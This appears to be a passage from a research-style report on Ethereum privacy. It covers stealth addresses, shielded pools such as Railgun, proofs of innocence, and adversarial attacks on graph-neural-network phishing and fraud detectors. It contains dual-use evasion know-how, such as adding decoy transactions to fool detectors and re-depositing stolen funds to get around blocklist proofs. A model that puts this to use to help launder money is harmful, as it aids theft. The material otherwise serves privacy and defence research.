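Stealth addresses make it harder to link a recipient's addresses to each other and to identify their owner. If Novak put a meta-address on her website, her 300 donors would pay 300 different addresses, and nobody could add up the donations from the ledger. The sender, amount and time of each donation would still be public. To spend the money, she would have to pay fees from each of the 300 addresses, and collecting the donations at one address would link them all.

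### Why researchers could link Umbra payments

Kovács and Seres collected Umbra payments made up to mid-2023 on Ethereum and three networks that extend it. They tried to identify the registered user who received each payment.

| Network | Withdrawn payments | Linked to a recipient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 9,680 | 4,696 | 48.5% |
| Polygon | 58,454 | 15,084 | 25.8% |
| Arbitrum | 19,033 | 12,513 | 65.7% |
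| Optimism | 15,963 | 8,403 | 52.6% |

Based on the counts, Kovács and Seres could identify the recipient for 39% of payments across the four networks. They write that they could do so for the majority, which is true of Arbitrum and Optimism but not overall.

Umbra recipients first register their public keys from an ordinary address, and many later moved the money they received to that same address. This mistake exposed 4,671 of the 4,696 linked payments on Ethereum. In Umbra's early days, only people with an ENS name could register, so some of these links led directly to a public name.

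Another rule linked payments in which the money went back to its sender. Kovács and Seres suspect these were mostly tests. On Ethereum, the rule matched 253 payments but added only 25 to the total.

Many users also gathered several stealth payments at one address. This shows that the payments probably had the same recipient, though it doesn't reveal which registered user that was. On Ethereum, it reduced uncertainty about recipients from 12.53 bits to 8.48, as if the number of equally likely recipients had fallen from about 5,900 to 360. One Arbitrum user collected 481 payments at a single address.

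Some of the links may be wrong. If a recipient spent the money at a shop that had also registered with Umbra, the rule would misidentify the shop as the recipient. To reduce such errors, the researchers counted a stealth address only if its owner had emptied it in one transaction. They had no list of true recipients, so they could not verify the 48.5% they linked.

One recommendation is that wallets refuse to send stealth payments to a registered address. This would prevent the most common mistake with very little effort, since a wallet can check the registry before each withdrawal. Users would still need another address for the withdrawn funds.

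### Railgun and other shielded pools

Like Tornado Cash, a shielded pool hides the link between deposits and withdrawals, but it also lets people pay each other inside the pool. *The Anonymity Gap* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cambridge analysis in which Railgun's share of transactions on the main Ethereum privacy protocols rose from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025.

Suppose Novak deposits 2 ether in Railgun. The pool records this as a hidden note that only she can spend. She then pays a friend 0.5 ether inside the pool, which uses up the first note and creates two new ones, one worth 0.5 ether for the friend and one worth 1.5 ether for her. An observer sees that one note was spent and two were created, but not their amounts or owners. Later she withdraws 1.1 ether to a new address. The ledger shows a deposit of 2 ether and a withdrawal of 1.1 ether, with no visible connection between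 them.

The depositing and receiving addresses, the token, and the amount and time of each transfer stay public. Users also pay fees, and an exchange may refuse money from a pool even where using one is legal.

On April 29, 2026, Railgun's pool on Ethereum held 81,734 ether, or 15% of all the ether users had ever deposited there. DefiLlama, a website that tracks such deposits, put the value held in Railgun at about \$80 million on July 30. The dates and methods differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

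#### Links from users' behaviour

Huseynov and colleagues tested 47,596 ether withdrawals from Railgun on Ethereum. The table shows how many they could match to a deposit. The rows overlap, so they add up to more than the total.

| Clue | Withdrawals linked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same address deposits and withdraws | 2,904 | 6.1% |
| Direct payment between the two addresses | 4,272 | 9.0% |
| A depositing address pays the withdrawal fee | 1,049 | 2.2% |
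| Amounts add up in a way that points to one depositor | 2,097 | 4.4% |
| Any of these | 8,398 | 17.65% |

The fee figure may be too low, because the team also reports that 1,049 fee-paying addresses had made deposits, and one address can pay for several withdrawals.

Huseynov and colleagues call using a relayer the most effective precaution. They reason that people often send ether from the deposit address to the withdrawal address to cover fees, and that a relayer makes this unnecessary. But they counted more ether transfers from the withdrawal address to the deposit address (3,620) than the other way (3,139). A relayer wouldn't stop people from sending withdrawn money back to the deposit address, so avoiding all contact between the two addresses is probably more important.

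Waiting before withdrawing also improves privacy. Half of the users who withdrew to their deposit address did so within 0.84 days, whereas ether stayed in the pool for about 183 days on average. If a pool receives 30 deposits a day and an observer correctly guesses that a user withdrew within a day, the user's deposit is one of about 30 candidates. Waiting 60 days raises that number to about 1,800, a gain of 5.9 bits of anonymity, provided the observer can't guess the delay.

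Huseynov and colleagues also advise against depositing or withdrawing round or unusual amounts. The warning about unusual amounts is convincing, because few other people will deposit or withdraw exactly 1.234567 ether. Round amounts seem safer than the advice suggests, because the team found that they are extremely common. A withdrawal of exactly 1 ether therefore has many possible sources, unless the same person deposited exactly 1 ether an hour before.

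Withdrawing a round amount also protects against deliberately marked payments. An attacker sends someone a private payment with distinctive final digits, such as 0.010000000000734519 ether, and watches for a withdrawal with the same ending. If the recipient withdraws a round amount, those digits stay in the pool. Béres and colleagues describe a version of this attack for Ethereum, but Huseynov and colleagues didn't test it on Railgun.

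#### Links from the protocol's own data

Guo and colleagues removed a deposit from the list of possible sources only if Railgun's public data ruled it out, without relying on users' habits or guesswork. For each withdrawal, they started with every address that had made an earlier deposit and applied four tests.

- Railgun stores its notes in separate trees of up to 65,536, and each withdrawal reveals which tree its notes come from.
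- A withdrawal also refers to a snapshot of that tree, so any note added after the snapshot is too new.
- The withdrawn token rules out notes that can only hold other tokens.
- The withdrawn amount rules out notes that are too large or too small to fit.

They then traced the remaining notes back through earlier private transfers to the addresses that could have deposited the money. On Ethereum, this reduced the number of possible addresses by 40% on average, so a user lost about 0.74 bits of anonymity. The average withdrawal still had 8,796 possible sources, and only 373 of 85,157 withdrawal transactions (0.4%) had just one.

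Rare tokens were the greatest danger. In one case, someone withdrew about 100 AAVE, the token of a lending service, from a pool that contained 63,213 notes at the time. Only 46 of those notes could have held AAVE, and all of them led back to the same address. The owner could be exposed without reusing an address or withdrawing in a hurry. Guo and colleagues advise users to judge a pool by how many people have deposited the same token, not by its total size.

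Starting a new tree reduces the number of candidate notes, but it harms privacy less than that drop suggests, because a note in the new tree can come from money in an old one. After each of the three tree changes on Ethereum, the typical number of candidate notes fell to between 550 and 791. In an example on Arbitrum, only seven candidate notes remained, but they led back to 1,014 possible addresses.

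The two studies suggest that behaviour exposes far more Railgun users than the protocol's data does, although one covers only ether and the other all tokens. An investigator could combine the two methods by starting with the shorter list of possible sources and then looking for behavioural clues.

#### Private accounts on Aztec

Aztec Labs relaunched its private wallet, zk.money, in September 2026. The wallet keeps balances and payments off the public ledger by using Aztec, a separate network built on top of Ethereum. But according to *Privacy Crypto Wallet Is Bringing Anonymous Payments to Stablecoins* (Torpey, 2026), the deposit is basically an ordinary Ethereum transfer, and the stronger privacy begins only after the money reaches Aztec.

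All these systems also carry the risk of software errors. In June, attackers took about \$2.2 million from each of two disused contracts in Aztec's earlier product.

### Proving that money is not on a list

Because thieves also use pools, honest users may want to show that their money didn't come from a theft without revealing which deposit was theirs. *zkMixer* (2025) describes two ways to do this. With a proof of innocence, a user shows that a withdrawal doesn't come from any deposit on a given list. Privacy Pools, a similar protocol, also lets a user prove that the withdrawal comes from a deposit on an approved list.

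An inclusion proof extends the statement that a Tornado Cash user proves. Let $R$ be the root of the tree with all deposits, and $R_A$ the root of a second tree with only the approved ones. The user proves knowledge of two secret numbers $s$ and $n$ such that

$$\mathrm{Hash}(s \,\|\, n) \text{ is a leaf under } R \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Hash}(s \,\|\, n) \text{ is a leaf under } R_A .$$

How much privacy remains depends on the size of the approved list. In a pool of 1,000 equal deposits, which starts with almost 10 bits of anonymity, a proof that excludes 40 deposits leaves 960 candidates and reduces anonymity by 0.06 bits. If the approved list has only 50 deposits, 5.6 bits remain. A longer list protects its users better but is more likely to include a thief's deposit.

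Railgun checks depositors against a blocklist. The owner of a listed address can't use the money inside the pool and can only withdraw it to the same address. Huseynov and colleagues attribute 710 withdrawals, or 1.5%, to this rule. The table counts these withdrawals under address reuse, so not every link in that row was the user's mistake. The figure doesn't show how many of these depositors had done anything wrong. If a classifier labelled Novak's fundraising account as phishing and the label reached the blocklist, she would lose access to the pool too.

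A thief can also evade this method by laundering money through the pool before asking for a proof, as *zkMixer* describes. Suppose someone steals 100 ether, deposits it, withdraws it to a new address without a proof, and deposits it again from there. The first deposit later appears on the list, but the second doesn't, so the thief can prove that the money comes from an unlisted deposit. Requiring a proof for every withdrawal would make this harder, but only if the list were updated before the thief's first withdrawal.

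### What other users' mistakes cost

As with Tornado Cash, each deposit that an observer matches to a withdrawal drops out of everyone else's anonymity set. The table shows the effect on a user who makes no mistakes in a fixed-amount pool of 1,000 deposits.

| Share of the other 999 deposits matched | Candidates left | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 801 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 501 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 101 | 3.3 |
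| 99% | 11 | 6.5 |

The careful user starts with almost 10 bits of anonymity and can lose a few without much harm, but the risk is much greater in a small group. Suppose the token and the timing have already reduced the candidates to 12. If each of the other 11 users has a 90% chance of being matched, only about two candidates will remain on average, including the careful user. There is a 31% chance that all 11 are matched, which would fully expose the careful user.

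The effect is weaker in Railgun, because one deposit can fund several withdrawals. Even after an observer matches a depositor to one withdrawal, that depositor could still be the source of another.

Huseynov and colleagues call privacy in a pool a public good. A person who joins a pool of 1,000 adds only 0.0014 bits to each member's privacy, but about 1.4 bits across all 1,000. The newcomer pays the fees and has to wait, while the other members get this benefit. Someone who needs privacy only for a day has little reason to leave money in the pool for months, although everyone else would be safer if they did.

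Splitting users between pools reduces this benefit. Hinkal, a protocol similar to Railgun, starts a separate pool with each new generation of its software. Guo and colleagues found that 23 of its 37 non-empty pools contained fewer than 1,000 notes. In the Ethereum pool they analysed, the average withdrawal had 202 possible sources, compared with 8,796 for Railgun. They recommend that developers carry old notes over when upgrading a protocol, so that users don't have to build up a new set of possible sources each time.

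People who never use a pool also depend on others for their privacy. Novak can keep two addresses separate for years, but a client who knows both can link them by publishing a list of payments with her name on it.

### The Ethereum Foundation's privacy work

Better default settings could protect people who never think about privacy. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, presented its privacy work that October. One team improves privacy protocols and makes them easier to use, and the IPTF helps institutions turn legal and practical requirements into technical specifications. The foundation is also building Kohaku, a toolkit that lets wallet developers add privacy functions, along with an example wallet.

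Kohaku has developed more slowly than some announcements suggested. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin unveils Kohaku, a privacy-focused framework for Ethereum* (2025) reports that the project's code included Railgun and Privacy Pools integrations in November 2025. But The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation's Kohaku Initiative Launches SDK for Wallet-Level Privacy Integration* reports that the Privacy Pools and Tornado Cash integrations were still in development when the Ethereum Foundation released an early version of the toolkit in May 2026. By then, the Railgun integration could send private transactions through ERC-4337's shared network of relayers.

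In late October, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Links Default Wallet Privacy to User Security* reported that the project listed integrations for all three protocols but labelled some components as unfinished and the Railgun package as under maintenance. Privacy Pools is already available in a consumer wallet, Ambire, which was among the first to adopt it.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Kohaku Roadmap* also lists several features that would address problems described earlier. The table separates existing code from plans.

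| Feature | Step it hinders | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private Railgun transactions through shared relayers | Linking | Worked in the May test version; package under maintenance in October |
| Tornado Cash and Privacy Pools inside a wallet | Linking | Integrations listed, some of the toolkit's components unfinished |
| A new address for each app by default | Linking | On the roadmap |
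| Hiding internet addresses and what a wallet looks up | Naming | On the roadmap |
| Fees in stablecoins (EIP-8141) | Linking through the first transfer | Draft, scheduled for 2027 |
| Private transfers built into Ethereum | Linking | Under discussion for the same upgrade |

A new address for each app would stop different apps from recognising the same customer, but only if the wallet also funds those addresses without linking them. If Novak uses ten apps and her wallet funds all ten addresses from her main account, the ledger will show ten transfers from one source. An observer could then link the addresses to each other and to the main account. To prevent this, the wallet would need to fund the addresses through a shielded pool or have someone else pay the fees.

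The example wallet is a browser extension for experienced users and, according to the roadmap, won't be a consumer product. The people most likely to reuse an address or withdraw within a day will benefit only if the developers of their current wallets adopt the toolkit and turn on its privacy functions by default.

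## Changing the transaction graph to mislead a model

Another possible defence is to add transactions so that a model misjudges the account. Unlike stealth addresses and shielded pools, which hide part of a payment, this leaves every payment visible. Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026), in *The Feature-Space Illusion*, fooled one type of graph neural network in 78% of attempts with only two or three extra transactions, but another type resisted 85% of attempts. Almost all experiments of this kind attack phishing or fraud detectors, so their results concern account-type classification. There seems to be no published test of whether extra transactions protect ordinary users from address linking, and the added transactions could even make users easier to name.

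### How an extra transaction changes the result

A GNN computes an account's embedding partly from its neighbours, so a new trading partner changes the embedding even though the older transactions stay the same. In the earlier example of a graph convolution, account A had traded with B and C, which had called contracts four times and twice, and the model gave a 61% probability of phishing. Suppose A now trades with a fourth account, D, which has never called a contract. This raises A's degree from 3 to 4, and A's new value is

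$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4\cdot 2}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{4\cdot 2}} \approx 2.12$$

instead of 2.45. The probability of phishing falls to 53%. A second partner like D lowers it to 50%, but further ones have no effect, because max pooling then picks B's value of 2.

The effect can be much larger in a network with attention. In the attention version of the example, B had 58% of the weight and A's new value was 2.73. If D has an attention score of 3, it gets 81% of the weight, and A's value drops to 0.52. Such high scores may be rare, but someone who knows the network's weights can search for an account that has one.

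Extra transactions can also push apart the vectors of two addresses with the same owner. Suppose the vectors are (4, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of almost 1. If new activity changes the second to (3, 1, 6), the similarity falls to 0.46. This hides the link only if many other candidates are now closer to the first address.

### What an account holder can change

Account holders can add transactions but can't delete any, so counts and totals can only rise, while averages and shares can move in either direction. Each added transaction costs a fee, and sending money to a stranger also means losing the amount sent. People who send money to another of their own addresses keep it, but the transaction publicly links the two addresses.

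Many published attacks don't account for these limits. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, cautions that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite edges as freely as researchers often assume. But being able only to add edges may not hinder an attacker much. In tests on other kinds of networks, *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022) found that adding edges generally did more damage than deleting them when the changes affected less than 20% of the edges.

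A bigger difficulty is that one transaction changes several features at once. A researcher can raise an account's average payment in a table without changing anything else. An account holder who raises it by making a large payment also changes the number of payments, the total, the gaps between payments and the fees. The attacker therefore has to find valid transactions that produce the desired feature values, which Frankart and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem.

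Account holders rarely know which model a company uses, and the company can replace it at any time. Transactions added to mislead one model stay on the ledger, where the next model can analyse them too.

Strangers can also change an account's neighbourhood by sending it payments. The experiments test whether a guilty account can look innocent. If a model is that sensitive to changes in the graph, someone could presumably also make an innocent account look guilty.

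### Experiments on fraud detectors

The simplest experiments test attacks on models that use a table of account features and no graph network. *Detecting Malicious Accounts showing Adversarial Behavior in Permissionless Blockchains* (Agarwal, Thapliyal and Shukla, 2021) used a generative program to create features of malicious Ethereum accounts. An ordinary neural network was more robust to these than the other models, and adding some of the generated accounts to its training data raised its balanced accuracy by 1.5%. *Hide and Seek* (Wen, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested four strategies for hiding phishing behaviour and found its feature-based detector "rather fragile".

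Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* that changing a single feature can be enough to mislead a model. In an earlier version of their study, *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024), the same change affected random forests, decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method very differently. These results probably overstate the danger, since there may be no real transaction that changes only one feature.

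Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *TEGDetector*, added transactions to the graph. They had noticed that a phishing account usually takes part in more than 90% of the transactions in its own subgraph, so they added random payments between the other accounts until the target's share fell to a chosen level, as low as 20%. Earlier detectors, including I²BGNN, lost 25 to 50 percentage points of accuracy. Their own model, which divides the history into ten time slices, lost 13.5 points and still classified 83% of accounts correctly.

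A scammer would struggle to copy this experiment. In a subgraph of average size, with about 1,700 transactions, lowering the share from 90% to 20% would take roughly 5,900 extra transactions. These would have to pass between victims and their trading partners, and the scammer controls neither group's accounts. The test also favoured the team's model, because the team added payments in only half of the time slices. A more basic problem is that the paper describes the input features as derived from the addresses' phishing labels. If those included the target's own label, the input already contained what the model was supposed to predict.

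Frankart and colleagues study an attack that is much closer to what a real account holder could do. It adds valid transactions to a dataset of 633,244 real Ethereum transactions among 30,231 addresses. The program chooses these additions using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, so the attacker needs access to a model. Attacks designed for one type of network often failed against another, so an attacker who guesses the wrong type may have less success.

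For comparison, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, used simulated bank payments. Their attacker knows the model completely and redirects illicit payments to other criminal accounts. A criminal could not redirect payments already on a ledger, but could plan future ones this way. They measured the damage by PR-AUC, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall.

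| Study | Model attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier phishing detectors | None, random additions | Often thousands of payments | Accuracy down by 25 to 50 points |
| Chen and colleagues | I²BGNN | Gradients | Additions in order of expected effect | F1 down from about 90% to 72.5% |
| Frankart and colleagues | GATv2, a network with attention | Gradients | Two or three transactions | 78.4% of attacks succeeded |
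| Frankart and colleagues | GraphSAGE | Gradients | New transactions | 14.8% of attacks succeeded |
| Heijmans and colleagues | Multi-GIN, on simulated bank payments | Complete | Up to half of the illicit payments redirected | PR-AUC down by up to a fifth |

In the last experiment, Heijmans and colleagues found that redirecting at most 5% of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%. At larger budgets, random redirection did much less damage than targeted redirection. These results contrast sharply with those for GATv2, but the two studies differ in their data, task and measure of success, so the networks alone may not explain the contrast.

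### Making models harder to mislead

Some design choices that researchers made for other reasons also protect a model from decoy accounts. Ethident, the classifier by Zhou and colleagues, keeps only each account's most important partners, to limit the size of the subgraph. Suppose it keeps the 20 partners that have exchanged the most ether with the target, and the 20th has exchanged 0.5 ether. If a thousand decoys each received 0.01 ether, none would enter the subgraph, because each would need more than 0.5 ether to displace a real partner.

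This rule stops small decoys but not well-funded ones, since owners keep the money they send to their own decoys. A ranking by number of payments offers less protection, because tiny payments count as much as large ones. An account with fewer than 20 partners has no protection, because every new partner fits into the sample. Most ordinary accounts have fewer than 20.

Random sampling helps busy accounts in a similar way. If an account has 300 real partners and three decoys, a random sample of 25 contains a decoy only about a quarter of the time. Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling may explain why GraphSAGE was so robust to their attacks. GraphSAGE also detected well on unaltered data, with an F1 score of 0.905, so its robustness didn't come with poor detection.

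#### Training on altered graphs

Ethident's contrastive training compares copies of a subgraph from which the program has randomly deleted accounts or edges. This should make the model less dependent on any single connection, but it prepares the model poorly for a deliberate attack. Suppose a subgraph has 27 real edges and three decoys, and the program deletes each edge with a probability of 10%. Only about one copy in 17,000 will lose all three decoys and keep every real edge.

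In adversarial training, a program searches at each step for the changes that do the most damage within a fixed budget, and the model trains on the altered graph. Heijmans and colleagues first tested this on artificial graphs, where a model had to find patterns such as loops of payments. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80% without adversarial training, but only to about 88% with it. On the simulated bank payments, a targeted attack reduced an adversarially trained model's performance about as little as random changes reduced that of a model without adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's performance on unaltered data hardly changed.

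The evidence from Ethereum is more mixed. Frankart and colleagues report that this training produced improvements of up to 53.6% for networks that learn how to weight each node's neighbours, but made sampling-based networks such as GraphSAGE worse. A company that uses GraphSAGE could therefore weaken its system by adopting the training.

A company could also watch for signs of tampering, but this is hard if it monitors only one statistic. Heijmans and colleagues made their attack preserve the number of short payment loops, which investigators associate with money laundering, and its effect fell by less than one point.

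#### Fewer features and smaller graphs

Another approach is to leave out features that an account holder can easily change. *Facilitating Feature and Topology Lightweighting* (2024), which introduced a compression method called TGC4Eth, compared detectors as the number of features was reduced from 29 to 9. GNNs lost only 1% to 2% of their accuracy, while LightGBM's decision trees lost up to 12% when the most important features were removed first.

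The experiment removed information but didn't add any false transactions, so it is better evidence that GNNs can do without these features than that they resist evasion, as the paper concludes. The result is still useful, since it suggests that dropping easily altered features does little harm to a GNN's performance.

The comparison also used a compressed graph, in which a program merges groups of accounts into single nodes. The experiment didn't test whether merging makes small decoys less effective, but it may, because one extra edge changes a large group less than it changes a single account.

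#### Retraining and combining models

Companies can retrain a model once investigators have labelled accounts that evaded it, although investigators will never label some of them. Companies can also use several types of network at once, which Frankart and colleagues consider promising because their attacks on one type transferred poorly to others. Even if an account had a 78% chance of getting past each of three models, and the chances were independent, it would get past all three only 47% of the time.

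### Korolev's simulated adversaries

Korolev tested whether the commercial screening system would give addresses used by simulated adversaries higher scores for financial crime than the background. The eight kinds of adversary included a money launderer that uses mixers, one that tries to cash out through exchanges, and one that exploits differences between countries' rules. Each learned by trial and error in a simulator that starts from real blockchain data.

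The system appeared to detect all eight adversaries when the simulation started from the 100 highest-scoring addresses in the graph, but it detected none when the simulation started from 2,000 random addresses. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the background average was 0.109. The largest rise above that average was 0.037, which is below the threshold of 0.05 that Korolev had set in advance. That adversary's average would be about 0.15, whereas an Ethereum address needs a score of at least 0.61 to be in the top 1%.

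The first run was misleading because the adversaries started among suspicious addresses and paid others from the same group. Their scores reflected this neighbourhood rather than what they did there. An innocent account in the same neighbourhood might have scored just as high, which is another form of guilt by association.

Korolev attributes the opposite verdicts to the choice of starting addresses and not to the adversaries' skill, so the verdicts don't show that the adversaries had learned to hide. The adversaries may simply have behaved unlike the criminals in the training data. Korolev also doesn't claim that the simulated economy resembles a real market, and the same system flagged addresses in 40 of 68 real events.

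The system uses GraphSAGE, the network that did best against Frankart and colleagues' attacks. A model that is hard to mislead about familiar kinds of fraud can therefore still miss behaviour that was not in its training data.

### What this means for ordinary users' privacy

The fraud experiments show that a few well-chosen transactions can change an account's label. In principle, the owner of an innocent account, such as the invented fundraiser's, could make such transactions to avoid a false phishing label. But the owner would have to choose them without access to the model, and a bad choice could make the account look more suspicious.

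Hiding a link between two addresses is harder than evading a fraud detector, because the second address has to rank behind many other candidates, while a fraudster only needs to get one score below a threshold. The 2022 tests on general networks show that embeddings from random walks, the type used in some linking studies, are sensitive to added edges. No one has shown that adding edges would protect an Ethereum user from a search among hundreds of thousands of accounts. BERT4ETH, the best model in such a search, learned to give more weight to rare trading partners, so extra payments to popular services might barely affect it.

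Extra transactions also can't remove a definite clue. If two addresses have both paid into the same exchange deposit address, that connection remains no matter how many other payments the addresses make or receive.

Decoy transactions can make it easier to identify a wallet's owner. Wang, Yang and colleagues usually needed only three transactions to match a wallet's internet traffic to its address, and three decoys sent from the same connection would provide those three. Mixers and shielded pools also have weaknesses, but researchers have measured how many candidates remain after a withdrawal, while nobody has a comparable figure for decoys.

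### Donors and thieves

Anything that hides a donor's payments from a hostile government can also hide a thief's. Decoy transactions probably benefit the thief more. Frankart and colleagues describe the cost of their attack as negligible compared with the proceeds of fraud, but the same fees could be a noticeable part of a small donation.

Thieves also have the advantage of needing to avoid detection for less time. Someone who has stolen stablecoins needs to do so only until they have swapped them for ether, which no issuer can freeze, whereas a donor to a banned opposition group may need protection for decades, against every model that anyone trains in that time. If screening companies learn to treat decoys as a sign of laundering, the donor could also come under suspicion for using them.

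Researchers differ in how much they publish. Korolev released the simulator's code but withheld its settings, the trained adversaries and the generated transactions, to avoid showing people how to evade detection. Frankart and colleagues released their attack framework so that companies can test their own systems. Their choice seems reasonable, because the attack works best with access to the model, which the company running a detector has and most thieves don't.
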